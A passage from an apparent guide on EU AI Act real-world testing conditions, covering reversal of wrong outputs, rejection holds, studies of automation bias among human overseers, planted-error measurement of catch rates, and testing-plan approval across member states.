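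The boundary has been less clear since *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), in which the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on credit scores produced by the German agency SCHUFA. As the law firm Bristows explains in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, the Court held that SCHUFA itself makes automated decisions when it produces scores that lenders draw on strongly. The Court also treated Article 22(1) as a prohibition in principle that applies even if the person affected never invokes it.

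According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, the Court relied on a finding that an insufficient score led the bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases". It also argued that if Article 22 did not apply, people would lose protections such as the right to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision.

By analogy, if recruiters almost always follow a software company's marks, the company may be making automated decisions about applicants, even though a recruiter clicks the button. The rate of agreement alone does not settle this, because the system in the example is right 90% of the time and careful recruiters would agree with it about as often. But if they agreed with 99% of the marks, they would overrule only 48, although 480 are wrong. The company would then struggle to argue that the recruiters decide for themselves. It also could not rely on the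 applicants' consent to the test, because under Recital 141 that consent is distinct from consent to the processing of personal data.

Withdrawing from the test, by contrast, applies only to the future. The governments' 2022 text would have let the provider keep using the data it had already collected. The compromise of October 2023 removed that permission and gave subjects the right to have their data deleted.

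| | Request for reversal or disregarding | Withdrawal from the test | Human intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Article 61(1)(d) of the AI Act | Article 60(5) of the AI Act | Article 22(3) of the GDPR |
| What it concerns | Any output about the subject | The subject's participation | Solely automated decisions with significant effects |
| Effect on what has already happened | Staff can undo it | None | A person looks at the decision again |
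| Must the other side agree? | The Act does not expressly require it | Yes | Yes, but the decision may stay the same |

The right to deletion can interfere with a reversal. If the company deletes an applicant's data as soon as she withdraws, it may also delete the log entries that show who received the wrong mark. It should first ask her whether she wants any output reversed, and explain why the order matters. She is still entitled to demand immediate deletion, so staff should be able to reverse the output on the same day. An applicant who withdraws and asks for a reversal should get both, since the Act doesn't forbid the employer to correct what it has already done.

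When an AI system is tested for law enforcement without the subjects' consent, the subjects do not know about the test and cannot ask for a reversal, so only the overseers can start one.

### Effects that nobody can undo

Some effects are easy to reverse and others are impossible, with a large group in between that people can reverse only for a while.

| Effect of a wrong output | What people can still do | What remains |
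|---|---|---|
| The system ranks an applicant 50th instead of fifth | Restore the order, if nobody has acted on it | Nothing |
| The employer rejects an applicant | Reopen the application while the post is vacant | Some delay, and she may have taken another job |
| The employer gives the post to someone else | Consider the applicant for the next vacancy | The lost post |
| A doctor does not treat a patient | Start the treatment late | Any harm from the delay, which may be permanent |
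| The police arrest the wrong person | Release him and correct the records | The time in custody, and perhaps a damaged reputation |

The first three rows can be stages of the same mistake. A low rank leads to a rejection, and a few weeks later somebody else has the post. The mistake becomes permanent even though the system does nothing further after the rejection. A provider should therefore ask how long each effect stays reversible and make sure its staff can find and undo a mistake within that period.

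Point (k) has no exception for irreversible effects. Compensation does not meet the condition, because it leaves the effect in place. A hospital could object that it could then never test a diagnostic system with visible outputs, since some wrong advice will always get past a doctor and some patients will suffer lasting harm. This objection is serious because the EU extended Article 60 to medical devices in 2026, presumably so that companies would use it for them.

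The most convincing safeguard is to make sure no irreversible step depends on the system's output. Before such a step, a qualified person should reach the same decision without relying on the system. In a radiology test, the radiologist could first read the scan and record her findings. The system could then add a suspicious spot to her list but not remove one. A patient would be no more likely to miss out on treatment than without the system, provided the radiologist does not read less carefully because she expects a second check.

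Patients also need protection from errors in the added spots, because a false one could lead to an unnecessary biopsy. A second radiologist who has not seen the system's marking could check the scan before anyone takes tissue. The hospital would lose some of the system's benefit, since a tumour that only the system can detect would not lead to a biopsy. In such cases it could order another scan, which usually does much less harm than a biopsy.

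This does not work when there is no time for a second decision. If a system warns that a patient is developing sepsis, both treating him and waiting can have permanent consequences. If doctors cannot make their own assessment quickly enough, the hospital should run the system without showing them its warnings, with a rule for revealing one in an emergency. A provider that learns nothing useful this way should test on past or simulated cases, even though the results will be less realistic.

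For the same reason, an employer should not sign a contract with anyone for a post while it may still have to reopen another applicant's rejection. Dismissing the person hired would harm a second person.

In law enforcement tests without consent, the ban on negative effects already rules out arresting anyone because of an output. The October 2023 compromise would also have required the provider's plan to include "a detailed analysis" of why the test would not harm the subjects. The final Act does not contain this requirement, but an authority could reasonably ask for the analysis before approving such a test.

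### Holding rejections for ten working days

In the recruitment test, the employer should hold every rejection for ten working days before it becomes final. During the first five, a colleague reads the application and the test supervisors look for patterns in the marks. On the sixth day, the employer tells the applicant that it does not plan to invite her, that the decision is provisional, and how she can ask for a new one. If she asks, the hold continues until she has an answer. An applicant on holiday may miss the deadline, so the employer should accept late requests while the post is vacant.

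With 20 rejections a day, about 200 applicants are on hold at any time. If recruiters follow half of the wrong marks, and half of those they follow are "reject" marks, they initially reject one applicant a day by mistake. About ten of the 200 would then be on hold by mistake, and the second reading should find some of them.

The employer will probably complain about the delay, because good candidates may accept other offers. But it can start interviewing the invited applicants at once. Only the job offer has to wait until the hold has ended for everyone who applied for that post. The employer should also keep one or two interview slots free so that applicants whose applications are reopened can still be interviewed.

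Ten days will not be enough to catch every fault. Suppose an engineer discovers on day 60 that the system has misread every CV with two columns, a layout used by 5% of applicants. By then, it has misread 120 applications. Only about 20 of them arrived in the last ten working days, and many of the posts that the other 100 or so applicants wanted may have been filled. The reviewers can reread all 120 applications in 12 hours, but most of these applicants will only get a place in the next round of hiring.

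A strict authority might regard this as a breach of point (k). The company could answer that no employer can keep every post open for the whole test, which is fair if it did what it could to find such faults early. Its answer would be much weaker if the problem had already appeared during the two weeks of silent running and nobody had looked at the results by file layout.

The last rejections will still be on hold when the six months of testing end. Reviewing them produces no new outputs, so the review is arguably not part of the testing. The company should state this in its plan, or stop showing marks ten working days before the six months end.

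### Rehearsing the reversal

Before recruiters see any real marks, the company and the employer should practise reversing wrong ones. They can do this during the two weeks of silent running, which last as long as one hold. The company enters 50 invented applicants for an invented vacancy into the employer's real software, with wrong marks that the recruiters follow on purpose. Staff then reverse all 50 rejections, 20 after a reviewer reports the mistake in the first five days, 20 after the invented applicant asks for a fresh decision, and ten after an engineer reports a fault on the final day of the hold.

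The company should define success before the drill. It could require that, within two working days, someone who has not seen the mark has made a new decision, every record in the log is correct, the message has reached the applicant's mailbox, and a second person has confirmed all this. If each reversal takes six minutes of reading and ten minutes of other work, the drill takes a little over 13 hours.

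Reversal may sometimes fail even if it worked in all 50 attempts. If each reversal has a probability *p* of failing, the chance that all 50 succeed is (1 − *p*)^50, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 5.8%. The company can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 6%, but it cannot rule out a rate of, say, 4%. If staff had to reverse 120 wrongful rejections during the test, a 6% failure rate would leave about seven applicants wrongly rejected.

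A longer drill gives a better guarantee, but the cost rises quickly:

| Successful reversals without a failure | Failure rate that the company can rule out with 95% confidence | Staff time |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | About 6% or more | 13 hours |
| 99 | 3% or more | 26 hours |
| 149 | 2% or more | 40 hours |
| 299 | 1% or more | 80 hours |

For the recruitment test, 50 seems a reasonable start, because the hold leaves time to repeat a failed reversal and the real reversals will add to the evidence. A hospital should want a lower failure rate if a failed reversal could leave a patient without treatment.

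The calculation assumes that the rehearsed cases are independent and resemble the real ones. If an engineer resets 50 applications with one command, the company learns little more than it would from resetting one. The cases should therefore involve different recruiters, file formats and times of day, including a day when one reviewer is away. Some invented applicants should have applied for two posts, since staff may correct one record and forget the other.

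If one of the 50 reversals fails, the company can rule out only failure rates above about 9%. It should then find the cause, fix it and run 50 new cases. Repeating only the failed case and reporting 50 out of 50 would hide the weakness the drill exposed.

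## Measuring whether overseers catch wrong outputs

The reversal drill starts with mistakes that somebody has already found. In a live test, a recruiter first has to notice that the system has marked a good applicant "reject", and may miss this even with the skill, time and authority to overrule the system. The company therefore needs to know how often its overseers catch wrong outputs. The Act does not set a method or a pass mark, but a provider that has never measured this will struggle to show that people "effectively" oversee the test, as Article 60(4)(j) requires.

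Automation bias can lead overseers to follow wrong outputs, and algorithm aversion can lead them to reject correct ones. If the system correctly marks an applicant "invite" and a distrustful recruiter overrules it, the applicant loses her interview, just as she would if the system had made the mistake.

### Why the override rate is not enough

The easiest figure to collect is the override rate, the share of all outputs that people overrule. In the recruitment test, 480 of the 4,800 marks are wrong, so an override rate of 10% may look ideal. But three very different teams could produce it:

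| Team | Wrong marks overruled | Right marks overruled | Override rate | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 480 of 480 | 0 of 4,320 | 10% | 0 |
| Careful | 432 of 480 | 48 of 4,320 | 10% | 96 |
| Guessing | 48 of 480 | 432 of 4,320 | 10% | 864 |

The guessing team does more harm than good, because the employer would have made only 480 wrong decisions by following every mark.

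The company needs two rates. The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that overseers overrule, and the false override rate is the share of right outputs that they overrule. Even a small false override rate can introduce many errors, because there are nine right marks for every wrong one. Recruiters who catch 60% of the wrong marks correct 288 decisions, but if they also overrule 6.7% of the right marks, they introduce about as many errors.

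The company should also count wrong "reject" and wrong "invite" outputs separately, because they may not matter equally. An applicant can lose a job because of a wrong "reject", while a wrong "invite" usually wastes an hour of the employer's time.

### Recruiters given discriminatory advice

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues) describes an online experiment that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran in 2023. The participants were 1,411 recruitment and banking professionals in Italy and Germany.

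The researchers first had 528 members of the public do sums for five minutes and play a game about repaying money. The professionals then chose whom to "hire" or "lend to" from 12 pairs of these people, based on their gender, age, nationality, education, income and an interview score. Recruiters earned more if the person they hired had solved more sums. Of the professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 got advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 got advice from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the professionals which AI was advising them, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

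Participants followed the advice only weakly. Even when the AI graded one candidate two points above the other, they chose that candidate only about 55% of the time, little more than chance. Most would have earned more by following the advice, and the researchers concluded that participants showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

The discriminatory advice still changed the outcome. Professionals who decided alone favoured women, whereas those with the generic AI discriminated against women and Italians. Professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. With the fair AI, the gender bias disappeared but the nationality bias did not. An employer that looked only at the override rate might have mistaken the recruiters' frequent disagreement with the system for effective oversight.

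The 13 participants in follow-up interviews and workshops put their company's interests above their own view of fairness when the two conflicted, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's account of the study, warns that human oversight may perpetuate discrimination.

These participants are the closest match to the overseers in the recruitment test, but the task was artificial. They saw six characteristics instead of an application, and no real job depended on their choice. The experiment does not provide a catch rate, but it suggests that an employer should not count on individual recruiters to stop a discriminatory system, even if those recruiters are good at spotting a misread CV.

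### Doctors given faulty advice

Most experiments with deliberately wrong advice come from medicine. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from the summer of 2025, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

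That figure probably understates the effect of a wrong answer, because it averages all six cases, including three with correct advice. If the errors did no harm in those three, the loss in the other three was about 28 points. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the course helped, but errors still misled doctors who had taken it.

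Experienced overseers catch more wrong outputs than inexperienced ones, but they still miss many. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

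An overseer who agrees with a wrong output has not necessarily followed it. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a crossover trial in which pathologists diagnosed with and without AI. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted observations, and the final diagnosis matched the wrong output in 93 of those 120 (77.5%). In 81 of the 93, the diagnosis had already been wrong without the AI, and only 12 had changed from right to wrong. Without this comparison, a company could overestimate automation bias and blame its system for mistakes that its staff would have made anyway.

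*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), another experiment with pathologists, found automation bias in about 7% of cases. Participants seemed more inclined to stick to their first assessment, whether the AI was right or wrong. Time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent but seemed to make it more severe.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered questions about skin diseases, then saw an AI system's answer with its sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When a physician had been wrong and the system was right, the physician adopted the correct answer 64.3% of the time. When a physician had been right and the system was wrong, the physician kept the correct answer in 31 of 48 cases, or 64.6%.

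The second figure leaves out cases in which the physician would have made a mistake alone, so it is not quite a catch rate. Within that figure, physicians who thought that a cited source supported the wrong answer kept their own correct answer in only 8 of 23 cases, compared with 23 of 25 when they saw no such support. The researchers did not assign the citations at random, so the cases with apparent support may have involved harder questions. Still, a recruitment company should expect a wrong mark with a plausible explanation to be harder to catch than one with no explanation.

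Two studies tried to reduce the problem. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors received advice from ChatGPT-5.1 that contained errors in half the cases. Some of them also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). However, these doctors may have relied on the three other models, which might miss the same errors.

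*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested whether withholding inaccurate outputs helps. Clinicians working alone chose the right treatment 62% of the time, and inaccurate advice significantly lowered their accuracy. Withholding that advice helped overall but made clinicians more likely to undertreat patients. Hiding doubtful marks could also skew recruiters' decisions if they read a missing mark as a bad sign, so a company that hides them should test for this effect.

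### Alerts in Kenyan clinics

These experiments mostly used cases that researchers had chosen. The best evidence from everyday work comes from Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi that tested an AI tool with OpenAI in early 2025. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) reports on 39,849 patient visits, although its two groups add up to 39,579. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

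The tool, AI Consult, read clinicians' notes in the background and showed a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians had to acknowledge a red alert but could then keep their original decision. Penda randomly gave half of the clinicians in each clinic access to the tool. It ran silently for the others, so the researchers knew which alerts those clinicians would have received.

Penda tracked the share of visits "left in red", meaning that the last response in at least one category was still red. At the start, the rate was 35–40% in both groups, so clinicians who saw the alerts were hardly more likely to fix the problem than those who did not. Penda's staff watched clinicians at work and found that the tool was often too slow, so engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds. Penda also coached clinicians individually, appointed respected colleagues to promote the tool, asked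 staff to write their notes during the visit instead of afterwards, and showed clinicians how they compared with their peers. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others.

The tool seems to have improved care once people used it. In the main period, independent physicians who did not know which group a visit belonged to found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool. In the first month, the reductions were 6% and 4%, and neither was clearly different from zero.

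The software checked the clinicians in this study, but people have to check the software in a real-world test, so a low left-in-red rate doesn't show that overseers catch wrong outputs. The independent physicians found a diagnostic error in only 46% of the visits left in red for diagnosis, so clinicians may have been right to ignore many of those alerts. An employer that coached recruiters to disagree with the system less often would be training them in automation bias. The employer would do better to copy Penda's practical fixes and look at each reviewer's figures separately, because Penda's average improved even though the clinicians with the highest left-in-red rates got worse again towards the end.

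In another study of Penda's clinics, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 records from 2024, when clinicians used an earlier version of the tool. The tool had made a harmful recommendation in 115 of them. Clinicians appeared to have adopted the advice fully in 25 of these cases and partly in 42, and had not acted on it in the other 48 (42%). The researchers found no resulting harm to patients.

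That 42% is the closest these studies come to a catch rate from real work, but it may overstate how often clinicians caught harmful advice, since some may have ignored the advice without recognising it as harmful. In 62% of all the records, the tool had not led them to change anything.

The second study, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), is a randomised trial with 103 clinicians and 9,691 patients that ran from April to July 2025. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the group with the tool and 2.0% in the group without, which was not a significant difference. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 918 as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 195 cases, and the experts considered their response unjustified in 716. Most of these unjustified responses must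 have involved good advice that clinicians did not follow, or followed only in part.

Only the three Penda studies were field studies, and their participants were clinicians treating patients rather than recruiters reviewing files. Rates of resisting wrong advice range from about 20% to about 65%, depending on the people, the task and how each study counted. None of these figures is a reliable estimate for the recruitment test, so the company has to measure how often its own overseers catch wrong outputs.

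### Checklists or experiments

Researchers disagree about how much measurement the law should require. Langer, Lazar and Baum compare checklists with experiments in *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements*.

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) shows what a checklist might contain. For one item, the assessor confirms that a human operator can take control at any time, and for another, that users can switch AI functions on and off. Such checks take little effort and are the same for every company. A company can also complete them before the system affects any applicant, which matters because the authority has to decide on the testing plan before the test begins.

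A recruiter with a working override button may still approve every mark within a minute, so checking that the button works does not show whether the recruiter catches wrong outputs. Langer, Lazar and Baum add that it is unclear how often to repeat such a check, or whether signs of non-compliance should trigger a new one. An experiment could show whether oversight works and how to improve it, but it takes considerable expertise in user studies, which a small company may not have.

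There are good reasons not to treat a single experiment as a certificate. It only shows how particular people handled particular errors in one week, and a company could rehearse its staff until they pass. These objections are weaker against small experiments that continue throughout the test with new cases.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, by Sterz and colleagues, argues that an effective overseer needs the power to change what the system does or causes, access to the relevant facts, control over their own actions, and intentions that fit the role. A sceptic might call this another checklist, and a harder one to apply, because auditors can't inspect an overseer's intentions.

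The conditions seem most useful for explaining a poor result. Recruiters who miss errors because the software shows only half of the application lack access to the facts. If they catch far fewer errors in the last hour of the day, tiredness has probably weakened their self-control. If they mostly overrule the system in favour of people like themselves, as some of the Joint Research Centre's participants did, the problem is their intentions, which more time per application would not fix.

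Before a real-world test, the company should go through a checklist to find anything that makes oversight impossible, such as reviewers having no way to overrule a mark. It should also measure the catch rate, because point (j) requires oversight to be effective and a checklist cannot show that.

### Planting errors in the recruitment test

There is no official guidance on this point, so the procedure below is a suggestion. It combines a baseline without the system, planted errors in invented applications, and blind second readings of real applications.

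The company invents 200 applications and gives 100 of them a wrong mark and the rest a right one. Without the right marks, reviewers could overrule the mark on every application that looked invented, and the company could not measure how often they overrule right marks. The wrong marks should copy the types of error that the system made on last year's applications, and all the marks should come with the same kind of explanation as real ones.

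One expert's opinion is not enough to decide which marks are wrong. When two physicians rated the same visit in the study by Korom and colleagues, their agreement on whether it contained an error was 0.22 to 0.29, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The company should therefore use an invented application only if three experienced recruiters, none of them reviewers in the test, independently reach the same decision about it.

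Measuring whether overseers catch unfair outputs is harder. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that an overseer in hiring has to consider EU non-discrimination law, which may not match the provider's statistical measure of fairness. If people can't agree on which result is fair, they can't tell whether automation bias distorted it. Some of the invented applications should therefore come in pairs that differ only in, say, the applicant's nationality, with the output "invite" on one and "reject" on the other. The two applications in each pair should go to different reviewers.

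For the baseline, one reviewer reads each application with the mark and another reads it without. The reviewers should swap roles halfway through so that differences in skill do not distort the comparison. At six minutes per reading, the 400 readings take 40 hours. Since the applicants and the vacancy are invented, the company can do this as a mock-up before the six months of testing begin.

During the test, the company adds ten new invented applications a week to the real queue, five with wrong marks and five with right ones. This takes the reviewers one hour a week. They should know from the start that invented applications will appear, but not which ones. The software must remove each invented application as soon as the reviewer has decided, so that no invented applicant takes an interview slot from a real one.

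The company should never plant a wrong mark on a real application, even if it plans to correct the mark later. If the correction failed, a real applicant would lose an interview because of the test.

Blind second readings show how reviewers handle the system's real errors. In this test, a colleague already reads the 20 or so applications that recruiters propose to reject each day. The employer should hide the mark and the first decision from that colleague. It should also add ten of the day's 20 proposed invitations so that the colleague cannot guess the first decision. The extra readings take an hour a day. If the two readers disagree, the third reviewer decides, also without seeing the mark, and the applicant benefits from any correction.

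The company can then count how many wrong marks the first reader overruled. Because it has checked only half of the proposed invitations, it should count each wrong mark in that half twice. It will still somewhat overestimate the share of errors the first reader catches, because the count leaves out errors that both readers miss.

### What to do with the result

The company has to set its thresholds before it sees any results. Suppose it decides that no more than 30% of the wrong marks may get through, or 144 over the whole test. The catch rate must then be at least 70%. To be reasonably sure of this, the company requires the lower end of the 95% interval to reach 70%.

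| Planted errors caught, out of 100 | 95% interval | Wrong marks that would pass, out of 480 | What should follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50% to 69% | 192 | Do not show marks on real applications yet |
| 70 | 60% to 78% | 144 | Plant another 100 errors before deciding |
| 79 | 70% to 86% | 101 | Start the test and keep measuring |
| 90 | 83% to 94% | 48 | Start the test and keep measuring |

If the reviewers catch 60, the whole interval lies below the threshold. At a catch rate of 60%, 192 of the 480 wrong marks would get past them, or about eight a week. Given the interval, the true number could be between about 150 and 240.

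If the reviewers also overrule five of the 100 right marks, a false override rate of 5%, the same rate in the live test would turn 216 correct decisions into wrong ones. With the 192 errors they miss, the employer would make 408 wrong decisions, only 72 fewer than if it had followed every mark. The 5% estimate is imprecise, with an interval from about 2% to 11%, so the reviewers might even be making the results worse.

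An overall figure of 60 can also hide a low catch rate for one type of error. If half the planted errors are wrong "invites" and half are wrong "rejects", the reviewers may have caught 40 wrong "invites" but only 20 wrong "rejects". Applicants would then have much less protection than the total suggests. The 70% threshold should apply to wrong "rejects" on their own, and the company will need to plant more than 50 of them to estimate that catch rate precisely.

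The second reading of proposed rejections gives some extra protection. If each reader independently caught 60% of the wrong "rejects", 16% would get past both, or about 38 of 240. The real number would probably be higher, because the two readers will tend to struggle with the same applications.

Suppose the reviewers decided 85 of the 100 applications correctly at baseline, when they saw no mark, but only 60 when they saw a wrong one. The wrong marks are then misleading them, and the company could ask reviewers to record their own decision before the mark appears. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, reports that people, including physicians, deferred more to an AI system when they saw its recommendation first. Deciding first doesn't fully solve the problem, since the physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues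 did so and still gave up 17 of 48 correct answers.

If the reviewers decided only 62 correctly without any marks, automation bias is not the main problem, and changing how the marks appear would help very little. The reviewers may need more time or experience, or the software may not be showing them the whole application.

After any such change, the company should test again with 100 new planted errors, because reviewers may remember the old ones.

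The weekly planted errors can reveal only a large drop in the reviewers' catch rate. There are 20 of them in four weeks, and if the reviewers catch 12, the 95% confidence interval for their catch rate runs from 39% to 78%. A workable rule is to hide the marks if the reviewers catch fewer than ten in four weeks. A team with a true catch rate of 80% would almost never trigger this rule, while a team whose rate had fallen to 40% would trigger it about three times out of four.

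### Why planted errors can mislead

Reviewers may do better on planted errors than on real ones. In the mock-up, they know the company is testing them, and half of the marks are wrong, compared with one in ten in the live test. People who rarely find mistakes tend to stop looking for them. The mammography study has the same weakness, because 30% of its later suggestions were wrong. The planted errors are also relatively clear, because the company has excluded every application on which its experts disagreed.

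Reviewers may also do worse on planted errors than on real ones. A reviewer who suspects that an application is invented has little reason to read it carefully, because no real applicant could lose an interview. She cannot phone the applicant about an odd date or ask the hiring manager whether a foreign certificate is good enough. A company that wants to look rigorous may also plant errors subtler than any its system produces.

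Nobody can say in advance which effect will be stronger, so the company should compare the share of planted errors that reviewers catch with the share of real errors they catch, as estimated from the blind second readings. If reviewers catch 80% of the planted errors but only 55% of the real ones, the planted errors are probably too easy or too recognisable. If they do better on the real ones, the invented applications may be unconvincing, or the second readers may be missing the same errors as the reviewers. Until the company knows why the rates differ, it should act on the lower one.

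## Getting the testing plan approved, and running and ending the test

Before recruiters see any marks on live applications, the company must set out its overseers, thresholds and reversal procedure in a testing plan and submit it to the market surveillance authority. The authority has 30 days to answer, and in some countries the plan counts as approved if it doesn't. It has very little official guidance on how to judge points (j) and (k).

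### What official detail exists

Article 3(53) of the EU AI Act defines the testing plan as a document describing a test's objectives, methodology, scope, monitoring, organisation and conduct. The definition mentions neither overseers nor reversal, so a plan could cover every listed item without addressing points (j) and (k).

Article 60(1) requires the European Commission to fill this gap by adopting an implementing act that sets out the detailed elements of the plan. No such act appears to exist as of early December 2026, and it may not be coming soon. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) summarises an internal Commission note from February that made the rules on sandboxes a priority for the year. The testing plan is not among the items listed in the summary.

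The implementing act on sandboxes has got further, but it doesn't help much with human control. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation* (2025), a draft that the Commission has not endorsed, would require safeguards for managing risks and a procedure for serious incidents, where the risks justify them. It doesn't cover who should oversee a test or how staff should reverse an output. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026), the Commission had not adopted any implementing act on sandboxes by 1 April 2026. There is no sign that it has since.

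The EU's data protection supervisor, in its comments on the draft, recommended that a sandbox plan also state which categories of personal data the participant may process and with what safeguards (EDPS, 2026). A company testing outside a sandbox could usefully include the same details in its testing plan.

Other official texts are only indirectly relevant. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, has a non-binding guide on human oversight, but it covers Article 14, not point (j). The European standard on human oversight was still in development in October 2026, according to European Parliament Research. On 4 December the Member States agreed common principles for regulatory sandboxes in general, not only those for AI. The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026) describes these principles as a recommendation.

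For now, then, the provider decides what to put in the plan and each authority decides whether that is enough.

### What to put in the plan

An official needs details to check, such as a roster of overseers to compare with the number of applications. A plan that promises "qualified overseers with sufficient authority" only repeats the law. The extract below shows how the company in the recruitment example could write the parts on oversight and reversal. The headings are suggestions, since no official template exists.

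| Item | Entry in the plan |
|---|---|
| Effect of the outputs | A recruiter sees the mark together with the full application, then decides. No mark takes effect without a recorded decision. |
| Reviewers | Three experienced recruiters, named in an annex with their experience and training records. Each reviews for at most five hours a day. |
| Workload | 40 applications a day take seven hours, including second readings. The three reviewers have 15 hours. |
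| Test supervisors | One at the company monitors marks and error rates by group. One at the employer monitors the queue, reading times and complaints. Each has a deputy. |
| Authority | Reviewers may overrule any mark without asking. Either supervisor may halt the test alone, but both must agree to restart it. |
| Catching errors | The lower end of the 95% interval for the catch rate must reach 70%, both overall and for wrong "reject" marks. |
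| Hold | Every rejection stays provisional for ten working days. The employer offers nobody the post until the hold has ended for everyone who applied for it. |
| Reversal | A reviewer who has seen neither the mark nor the first decision decides afresh. Within two working days, a second person confirms that every record is correct. |
| Rehearsal | Staff reverse 50 invented rejections without a failure before recruiters see real marks. The company sends the authority the result. |
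| Requests | Applicants write to a named person at the employer, whose address is in the consent information and in the message about the outcome. |
| Known limits | If a fault comes to light after the hold, the employer rereads every affected application. Where the post is gone, a successful applicant gets a place in the next round. |

Leaving out the last row would be worse for the company than including it, although the company may be reluctant to admit that some rejected applicants will miss out on a job they might have got. The authority might discover the problem during the test, and the company could then no longer argue that it had been open about it.

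An official with little time could check the reviewers' workload first, because simple arithmetic is enough to reject a plan with too few reviewers. The official could then check whether the hold lasts longer than it usually takes to find a mistake.

Article 60 has no procedure for changing an approved plan. The company should therefore list in advance the changes it may make on its own, such as replacing a reviewer with an equally experienced one. It should ask for new approval for any change that weakens applicants' protection, such as shortening the hold or letting marks take effect automatically.

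### Submitting the plan and waiting for an answer

A test with one employer in Germany and another in Spain needs two approvals, one from each country's authority.

A country may also have several authorities. Germany's draft law would make the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network regulator, the central authority, according to *AI Act Durchführungsgesetz* (2026), a summary by the industry association KI Bundesverband. Sectoral regulators would remain responsible for their own fields, such as BaFin for AI in finance, and the 16 federal states for areas including education. Under this arrangement, the Bundesnetzagentur would handle a test of recruitment software, and a state authority would handle a test of exam-marking software.

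Whether the authority's silence counts as approval after 30 days depends on national law, which differs a good deal from country to country:

| Country | General rule | Consequence for a test |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Section 42a of the Administrative Procedure Act recognises tacit approval only where legislation provides for it | The government's draft AI law did so, after 30 days |
| Spain | Under Article 24 of Law 39/2015, silence approves an application unless another law provides otherwise | Silence probably counts, unless a special rule excludes it |
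| Netherlands | Under Article 4:20a of the General Administrative Law Act, silence counts only where a legal provision makes that rule applicable | The provider should wait for a decision unless it finds such a provision |

Germany's final law, dated 22 July 2026, appeared in the Bundesgesetzblatt as the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). Parliament may have changed the draft's section on tests, so a provider should check the final text. In the Netherlands, a company risks running an unapproved test if it relies on the argument that Article 60 is itself the provision that Dutch law requires. That argument is circular, because Article 60 refers the question back to national law.

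KI Bundesverband (2026) welcomed the German rule as a strong signal against delays that hold back innovation. A fixed date is worth a lot to a start-up that pays its engineers while it waits. The drawback is that the date may arrive before anyone at the authority has read the plan.

That matters most for points (j) and (k), which an overworked authority is most likely to leave unexamined because checking them takes judgement. An official can quickly check whether a company has a representative in the EU, but it is harder to assess whether people can "effectively" reverse an output.

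Silence from the authority gives the company the approval required by point (b), but it doesn't show that the test meets the other conditions. Article 76 lets the authority intervene whenever the conditions are not met, however the approval came about. After silence, the company would therefore have a weak argument that an authority that had the plan for a month cannot later complain about a ten-day hold described on its first page. A court might have some sympathy for that argument if the authority had expressly approved the plan.

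The company can reduce the risk by asking direct questions in its cover letter, such as whether the authority considers ten working days long enough for point (k). An answer would give the company some guidance, and even without one it could show that it had raised the issue. The authority may respond with questions of its own. Article 60 leaves open whether a request for more information counts as an "answer" that prevents tacit approval, so it is safer to assume that it does.

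After the 30 days, the company should ask for written confirmation that the approval has taken effect. German and Spanish administrative law both entitle applicants to this confirmation.

These differences could encourage providers to seek out lenient authorities. The European Parliamentary Research Service warns that companies might deliberately choose less stringent sandboxes. The same could happen outside sandboxes, since a company with customers in several countries can start testing wherever the authority is least likely to ask questions.

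### Registering, starting and extending the test

Before it starts, the company has to register the test in the EU database. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 9* reproduces the information it must enter and keep up to date:

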